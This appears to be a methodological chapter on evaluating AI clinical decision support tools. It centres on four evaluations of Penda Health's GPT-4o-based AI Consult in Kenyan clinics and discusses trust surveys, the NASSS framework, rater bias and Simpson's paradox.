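In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) used a convergent design at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. They surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians, only 22 of whom had used AI in clinical practice, and interviewed 11. In the survey, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable ward patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one. In the interviews, 10 of the 11 preferred a mock alert that let them accept or reject a change to an order over one that made the change automatically.

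Darla and colleagues used mock-up alerts and hypothetical patients, and they state that they measured acceptability, not use. They also warn that the designs clinicians prefer may not be the most effective, since busy staff can easily miss an optional alert. No survey before the launch could have measured how far emergency doctors' use of SHAKED would fall within four weeks.

An attitude study is still worth doing before anyone builds the tool, when there is no use to observe. It can reveal objections that would be hard to address later.

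The study's joint display also shows how the method can go wrong. It labels the relationship between strands as "convergent", "complementary", "expansion" or "emergent", but has no label for disagreement. One row puts preferences for alert designs in the survey column, although they came from the same 11 interviews as the explanations beside them. The agreement between the columns in that row is therefore not independent confirmation.

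The display omits a possible disagreement. Darla and colleagues suggest testing AI first on less severely ill patients, because clinicians trust it more for those patients. But when five prescribers, including doctors, discussed a patient in septic shock, they were sceptical about AI for simple, protocol-driven steps and more open to it for complex ones, such as choosing drugs to raise blood pressure. Sivaraman and colleagues heard similar views on their ward visits. Clinicians may have the most trust in AI for cases where they don't much need its help. Starting with easy cases would then be safe but might show little benefit. Five people are too few to settle this, but a row marked "contradicts" would have shown what to study next.

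### What a framework adds

Some evaluators use a published framework to decide what to look at. NASSS, which stands for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability, has seven domains: the condition, the technology, its value, the people who must adopt it, the organization, the wider context, and change over time. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) applied it to software for UK family doctors. Patients described their problem in an online questionnaire, and the software suggested which team should respond, by what means and how urgently.

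The domain on adopters covered people whom an accuracy test would leave out. Up to five people might be involved in one request: the patient, the person who accepted or changed the suggestion, the person who contacted the patient, the person who booked the appointment and the person who dealt with the problem. The staff who accepted or changed suggestions were doctors in some practices and administrators in others. The developers had designed the screens for practices with a dedicated team of doctors, which discouraged use elsewhere.

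The most useful finding concerned urgency labels. To prepare for the software, practices replaced eight labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with three: "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label had a matching new one, so the share of patients at each level should have stayed about the same, but it shifted significantly before the algorithm had any influence. A before-and-after study that ignored the relabelling could have attributed this shift to the AI. Evaluators could see the shift in the numbers, but they had to know about the new labels to interpret it.

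In other domains, the framework added little. The "condition" domain is meant for tools that deal with a particular illness, but this tool had to handle anything from an ear infection to an ingrowing toenail. The "organization" domain covers a single organization, so Wilson and colleagues had to extend it to cover several practices. They had too little time to study change over time, so that part mostly lists things to watch for in future.

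They also applied NASSS afterwards, so they could use it to organize their findings but not to decide what other evidence to collect. For example, they learned little about who in each practice had decided to adopt the software. A framework becomes a checklist when evaluators write a paragraph under every heading even when they have nothing to report. A better approach is to go through the domains before the fieldwork, choose the two or three most likely to affect the result, and write a question for each that could have a disappointing answer. Evaluators can return to the other domains if something unexpected happens.

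### Anecdotes, and numbers without context

Critics who dismiss qualitative findings as anecdotes are right about claims of frequency. Evidence from thirteen workers in one office cannot show how often hotline staff in general give in to pressure. But one well-documented case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens, as the screener's changed recommendation did. It can also reveal a cause that nobody had thought to measure.

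A short visit may miss some of what workers do, so not seeing a behavior in one morning is weak evidence that it never happens. If workers do something in 10% of decisions, an observer has about a 52% chance of seeing it at least once in seven decisions, and an 89% chance in 21. These figures assume that the decisions are independent and that the observer's presence doesn't change what workers do.

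Fieldwork provides more than anecdotes when evaluators state how they chose people and cases, look for examples that do not fit their conclusion, and check it against other material. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions instead of interviews. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and attributed disagreements to the algorithm's emphasis on the past and its lack of context. Kawakami and colleagues had heard much the same in Allegheny. When what people tell a researcher matches what they say to each other, the evidence is stronger than a few more interviews would provide.

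Critics of performance measures say that numbers leave out context. Evaluators can partly address this by recording more, such as the shift, the staffing level and the date of every software change. Measuring the wrong thing is a more serious problem. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging hotline workers by the tool's own targets to judging a player at "a game they are not actually playing". Collecting more of the same data would not help. Evaluators would have to ask the workers what a good decision achieves and build a measure from their answers, such as whether the child was seriously harmed in the weeks after the call.

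Numbers also show patterns that workers cannot see from their own cases. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues, "I have no idea what races people are." A worker handling one family at a time could not have noticed that the tool alone would have produced a racial gap of 18 points, or that workers' combined decisions reduced it to 7.

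## A worked example: four evaluations of one tool in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool sends a patient's notes, without identifying details, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows the model's comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Most users are clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own.

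Penda and outside researchers evaluated the tool in four ways between February 2024 and July 2025. The fourth evaluation, a randomized trial, found better records but no clear benefit to patients. Each of the first three, read alone, would suggest that the tool was a success.

### An audit and an uptake study of the first version

In the first version, a clinical officer had to click a button to get advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's quality team checked 100 randomly chosen cases soon after the launch and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too few notes to judge. The team found no unsafe advice.

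The 99 cases contained no harmful advice, but the true rate could still be about 3%. The reviewers also worked for the company that had introduced the tool. Their written comments were more useful than the scores because they recorded many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct advice.

Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, then studied who used the tool and why. The system logs covered 258,106 visits over eight months, and the share with AI advice rose from 4% to 47% in that time. Researchers from PATH, a global health organization, also spoke to 42 staff in interviews and group discussions. They picked eight clinics with a mix of high and low use, then chose staff at random within each so that enthusiasts could not volunteer themselves.

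Several clinicians said they used the tool only for complex cases, or occasionally to confirm a decision. A clinician who is confidently wrong about a case that looks simple would never click the button. Staff also complained that the internet was slow, that the tool recommended drugs they could not get in Kenya, and that the model had mistaken a cough syrup for an antibiotic.

### What 99.5% approval cannot show

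Clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were positive. If they would have approved of only 80% of the responses they did not rate, overall approval would be 86%. The ratings also leave out everyone who did not click the button, including anyone who had given up on the tool.

People who need advice are often poorly placed to judge it, so a positive rating doesn't show that the advice was right. It also doesn't show that the clinician acted on it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both points from a separate review of the tool's first version. Trained Kenyan physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024. In 62% of them, the clinician had changed nothing in response to the tool. The physicians judged that 7.8% of the tool's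 responses contained harmful advice, though they found major safety concerns in only 2.5%.

If 7.8% of responses were harmful, an audit of 99 cases would almost certainly have found some. If only the major concerns count, the audit had about an 8% chance of finding none. The results therefore probably differ mainly because the reviewers had different ideas of what counts as harmful. The later review also covered only the longest of the tool's four kinds of response, which clinicians used less than the short summary.

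Harmful advice appeared in the final notes in 58% of the cases where the tool gave it, while helpful advice reduced an existing risk in only 22% of the cases where it could have. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice. That comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers rechecked the major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing an error already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice. The researchers found no patient who was harmed as a result.

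### From a button to automatic alerts

Penda released a second version in January 2025. It runs automatically each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and responds with one of three colours:

- **Green:** a tick shows that the tool has found no concerns.
- **Yellow:** a bell shows that there is advice, which the clinician can open or ignore.
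- **Red:** a pop-up describes a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision as it is.

The design fixed the main problem from the uptake study, since clinicians no longer had to suspect an error to get help with it. Penda changed several details after testing the design with clinicians. It had first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming.

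### The 2025 comparison

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and selected the physicians who rated the records, and OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper.

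#### Finding out why clinicians ignored red alerts

Penda also ran the tool silently for the clinicians who did not have it, so the team could calculate the "left in red" rate for both groups. This rate is the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the record was red. At the start, it was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts seemed to change little.

The rate could not show whether clinicians had missed the alerts, left them unread or disagreed with them, so Penda staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic. The staff found responses were arriving too late because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Tests before the launch had not revealed the slowdown. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, when the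 advice could no longer help.

In March, Penda began promoting the tool. Colleagues who used it well coached others, managers praised clinics that did well, and each clinician with the tool learned how their "left in red" rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

#### Fewer errors in the records

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. The table shows how much less often errors occurred with the tool. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also rated the records, using the same instructions as the physicians.

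| Part of the visit | First month, physicians' ratings | From March, physicians' ratings (95% confidence interval) | From March, GPT-4.1's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 17% fewer errors | 32% fewer (22 to 41) | 47% fewer |
| Tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer (1 to 19) | 10% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer (7 to 24) | 19% fewer |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer (7 to 18) | 22% fewer |

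Korom and colleagues credit the promotion for much of the improvement after the first month. That is plausible, but the software also became faster and clinicians had more practice. The first month's reductions for diagnosis and treatment were also too uncertain to rule out a similar effect from the start. The results from March onwards measure the tool and the coaching together.

The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. The treatment error rates are too high to count only serious mistakes, so the physicians must have used a broad definition of error. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the unusually high starting rates and the non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

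The physicians also disagreed often. When two of them judged whether the same record contained an error, their agreement scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement cannot explain the tool's advantage, but it makes the estimate of 29,000 treatment errors avoided each year across Penda's clinics much less certain than it sounds.

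#### What patients reported

Eight days after the visit, Penda phoned patients and asked how they felt. Only about 39% answered. In the group with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Patients' reports were also a doubtful measure of good care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Some may have gone elsewhere because a clinician had rightly refused them an antibiotic. A tool that reduced unnecessary prescriptions could therefore score worse on this measure.

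Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but they included the death of a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The software was running silently and had produced several red alerts that nobody saw. An ethics committee should consider this serious risk before any study that runs a tool silently during live care.

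### The 2026 randomized trial

The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the comparison ended, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had no role in the study, although it had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which patients' clinicians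 had the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the record | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the record | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

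The last two rows come from 2,000 records that the panel rated. The trial gives strong evidence that the records improved, but the effect on patients remains uncertain. The interval for treatment failure includes both a 45% reduction in the odds and an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A reduction of 13 would be more than half the control group's failure rate, though the researchers call any benefit "probably modest".

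#### A thousand red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel thought the clinician's choice to follow or depart from the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, the other 521 were among the 805 cases in which they departed from it fully or partly. So when clinicians departed from the advice, they were usually not protecting patients from bad advice.

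Reviewing red alerts cannot reveal the errors that the tool missed. In the 2025 comparison, physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green.

### How the raw rates and the adjusted ratio can disagree

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, yet the adjusted odds ratio suggests that the tool reduced it. This can happen when the two groups of patients are unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

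This example is hypothetical because the main results do not include the number of failures in each clinic. One clinic has sicker patients, most of whom see a clinician with the tool, and the other has healthier patients, most of whom see a clinician without it.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 36 of 1,200 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
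| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 12 of 1,200 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) | 28 of 1,600 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within the same clinic avoids the problem, and the trial's adjustment for clinic does roughly that. The adjustment for individual clinicians could also have mattered. If a few clinicians with the tool saw many patients and had many failures, they would raise the raw rate considerably but affect the adjusted result less.

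The adjusted ratio is therefore the better estimate, but anyone relying on it should want to see failures broken down by clinic and arm. The researchers report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 are not independent confirmations. Assigning clinicians separately within each clinic, as Penda did in 2025, would have made the groups more even from the start.

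### Why better records did not clearly help patients

#### Few failures and too small a sample

The researchers say treatment failure was rarer than they expected, but the control group's rate matched the 2% they had planned for. The more important problem was that they had planned to detect a fall to 1%, which assumes the tool would prevent half of all failures.

The 2025 comparison suggests a much smaller effect. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of these errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting this drop would take about 64,000 patients in each arm, if the patients of one clinician are as similar as the researchers assumed. A co-author, Bilal Mateen, gave a similar total, about 139,000 patients, in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The comparison had only just ended, so the planners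 could not use its results. If they had waited a few months for them, they might have chosen a different primary outcome.

Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Other benefits could take longer than 14 days to appear. A clinical officer told NPR that a yellow alert had prompted her to listen to the heart of a baby who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, the baby would probably have gone home, and a call two weeks later might well have recorded a recovery from the cold.

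#### High standards before the tool arrived

Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback. According to Korom and colleagues, an earlier set of automatic reminders, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from about 40%, the national level, to over 90%. That would leave the tool less to improve.

The physicians' ratings of the records suggest the opposite, with treatment errors in more than half of visits. Both figures can be true if the guidelines cover a few common conditions and the physicians looked for any shortcoming. The clinics had plenty of room to improve by the physicians' standard, but very little as measured by patient outcomes within two weeks. High baseline quality is therefore a weak explanation for the result as a whole, though clinics with poorer care might gain more.

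#### Advice that clinicians did not follow

The evidence for this explanation is much stronger and comes from both versions of the tool. Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the records reviewed from 2024 and fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts reviewed in the trial. Since the panel approved of most of those alerts, a more accurate model would not solve this problem by itself, though it could still help by catching errors that GPT-4o missed.

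The trial cannot show how much the missed opportunities mattered. The researchers switched the tool off in the control group instead of running it silently, so nobody knows how often those clinicians corrected the same kinds of problems unprompted.

#### No promotion during the trial

The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, because the researchers wanted to test it under routine conditions. The lack of incentives may have weakened the tool's effect. In 2025, the "left in red" rate fell only after Penda made the software faster and started coaching.

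However, the records improved in the trial even without promotion, and patients' reports did not clearly improve in 2025, when Penda was promoting the tool hard. Promotion may well increase the benefit, but measuring by how much would require a trial that randomly assigned coaching as well as the tool.

#### A control group that already knew the tool

Penda's staff had been using the first version of the tool since early 2024, and half of its clinicians had used the second version in the weeks before the trial. Some clinicians in the control group had therefore almost certainly used the tool already.

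They may have learned from it. In the 2025 comparison, the share of visits in which the tool's *first* response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among those without it. One clinician also wrote of a "ripple effect on non users of AI". Any such contamination would make the trial underestimate the tool's effect by an unknown amount.

### When the tool changes the measure

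In both the comparison and the trial, raters judged the quality of care from notes that the tool had helped to write. Clinicians in the trial could copy its suggestions into the record. Keeping raters unaware of who had the tool prevents deliberate favouritism, but they may still prefer a fuller note.

Physicians who grade care from clinicians' notes can mistake better notes for better care. Suppose that clinicians make the right diagnosis in 70 of 100 visits, but their notes contain enough detail to support it in only 55. The tool prompts them to write more, which raises that number to 62. A physician who sees only the notes would count 45 errors without the tool and 38 with it, a 16% reduction, although no patient received a different diagnosis.

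By the end of the 2025 comparison, the typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction in errors was in the patient's history, the part of the visit that depends most on what the clinician writes down.

A study in Nigeria tested the problem directly by having physicians at the clinic assess the patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues report in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after receiving a language model's feedback. Academic physicians who read the notes rated the AI-assisted plans more highly, but the physicians on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

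The Kenyan trial also measured some specific decisions, which depend less on how well a clinician writes. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the tool (4.7% of adults, versus 5.5% without it). Correct use of antibiotics for fever did not clearly change either, though with only 315 patients the trial could have missed a substantial improvement. But spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. The researchers chose this spending analysis after the trial, so it is only tentative evidence that clinicians prescribed differently.

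The "left in red" rate has a similar weakness, because the tool itself determines whether the clinician has fixed the problem. A clinician can turn a red alert green by treating the patient differently or by adding a sentence to the notes. Penda checked the measure by comparing it with physicians' ratings. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red, 54% of those left in yellow and 34% of those left in green. For tests, the error rates were about 30% whatever the colour, so the measure was almost useless for judging whether clinicians had ordered the right ones.

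Using a language model as the rater can add to the bias. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did, perhaps because GPT-4.1 favors the kind of note that the tool, which runs on another OpenAI model, had prompted clinicians to write. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 is therefore a consistent rater, but its ratings could still be biased toward the notes the tool encourages.

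An evaluator can avoid much of this by collecting some evidence that the tool cannot affect. A second clinician could examine a random sample of patients without seeing the first clinician's notes. Trained actors could visit clinicians in both groups and describe the same symptoms, chosen so that the evaluator knows the right diagnosis in advance. Both methods are expensive, but a few hundred such visits would show whether the evaluator can trust the ratings of the other records.

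### The four evaluations in a joint display

| Question | Audit of 100 cases | Uptake study | 2025 comparison | 2026 trial | How they relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the advice sound? | No unsafe advice in 99 cases | 99.5% approval, but staff describe errors | Treatment errors in 34% of visits left in green | 92% of red alerts safe and appropriate | The comparison **qualifies** the rest: most alerts are sound, but the tool misses errors |
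| Do clinicians act on it? | Often not | They skip it when they feel sure | "Left in red" fell from 35–40% to 20% | They fully followed 19.5% of red alerts | The fieldwork **explains** part of the low figures: overconfidence, delays and late note-taking |
| Do the records improve? | A few examples | Not measured | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high | The numbers **agree**, but share the same weakness |
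| Do patients do better? | Not measured | Not measured | 3.8% not feeling better, 4.3% without the tool | Adjusted odds ratio for failure 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Both are **compatible** with a small benefit or none |

A manager who had only the audit or the approval figure would have kept the button, and clinicians would have gone on skipping it when they felt sure. Someone who read only the comparison would have estimated that the tool could prevent tens of thousands of errors a year, and the company might have dropped the tool if it had seen only the trial. Together, the studies show where the benefit may be lost. The advice is usually sound when the tool raises a serious concern, but clinicians often act on only part of it. Some of the apparent improvement may exist only in the notes. Most patients recover within two weeks anyway, so even a real improvement in their care would rarely change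 the outcome the trial measured.

A more informative next trial could therefore concentrate on patients whose outcome depends most on the clinician's decision, such as infants with a fever or adults with chest pain, and follow them for longer. The researchers would have to choose these patients by age, symptoms or vital signs recorded before the tool responds. Choosing everyone with a red alert would be simpler, but the two groups would no longer contain the same kinds of patient, because clinicians who learn from the tool trigger fewer red alerts.
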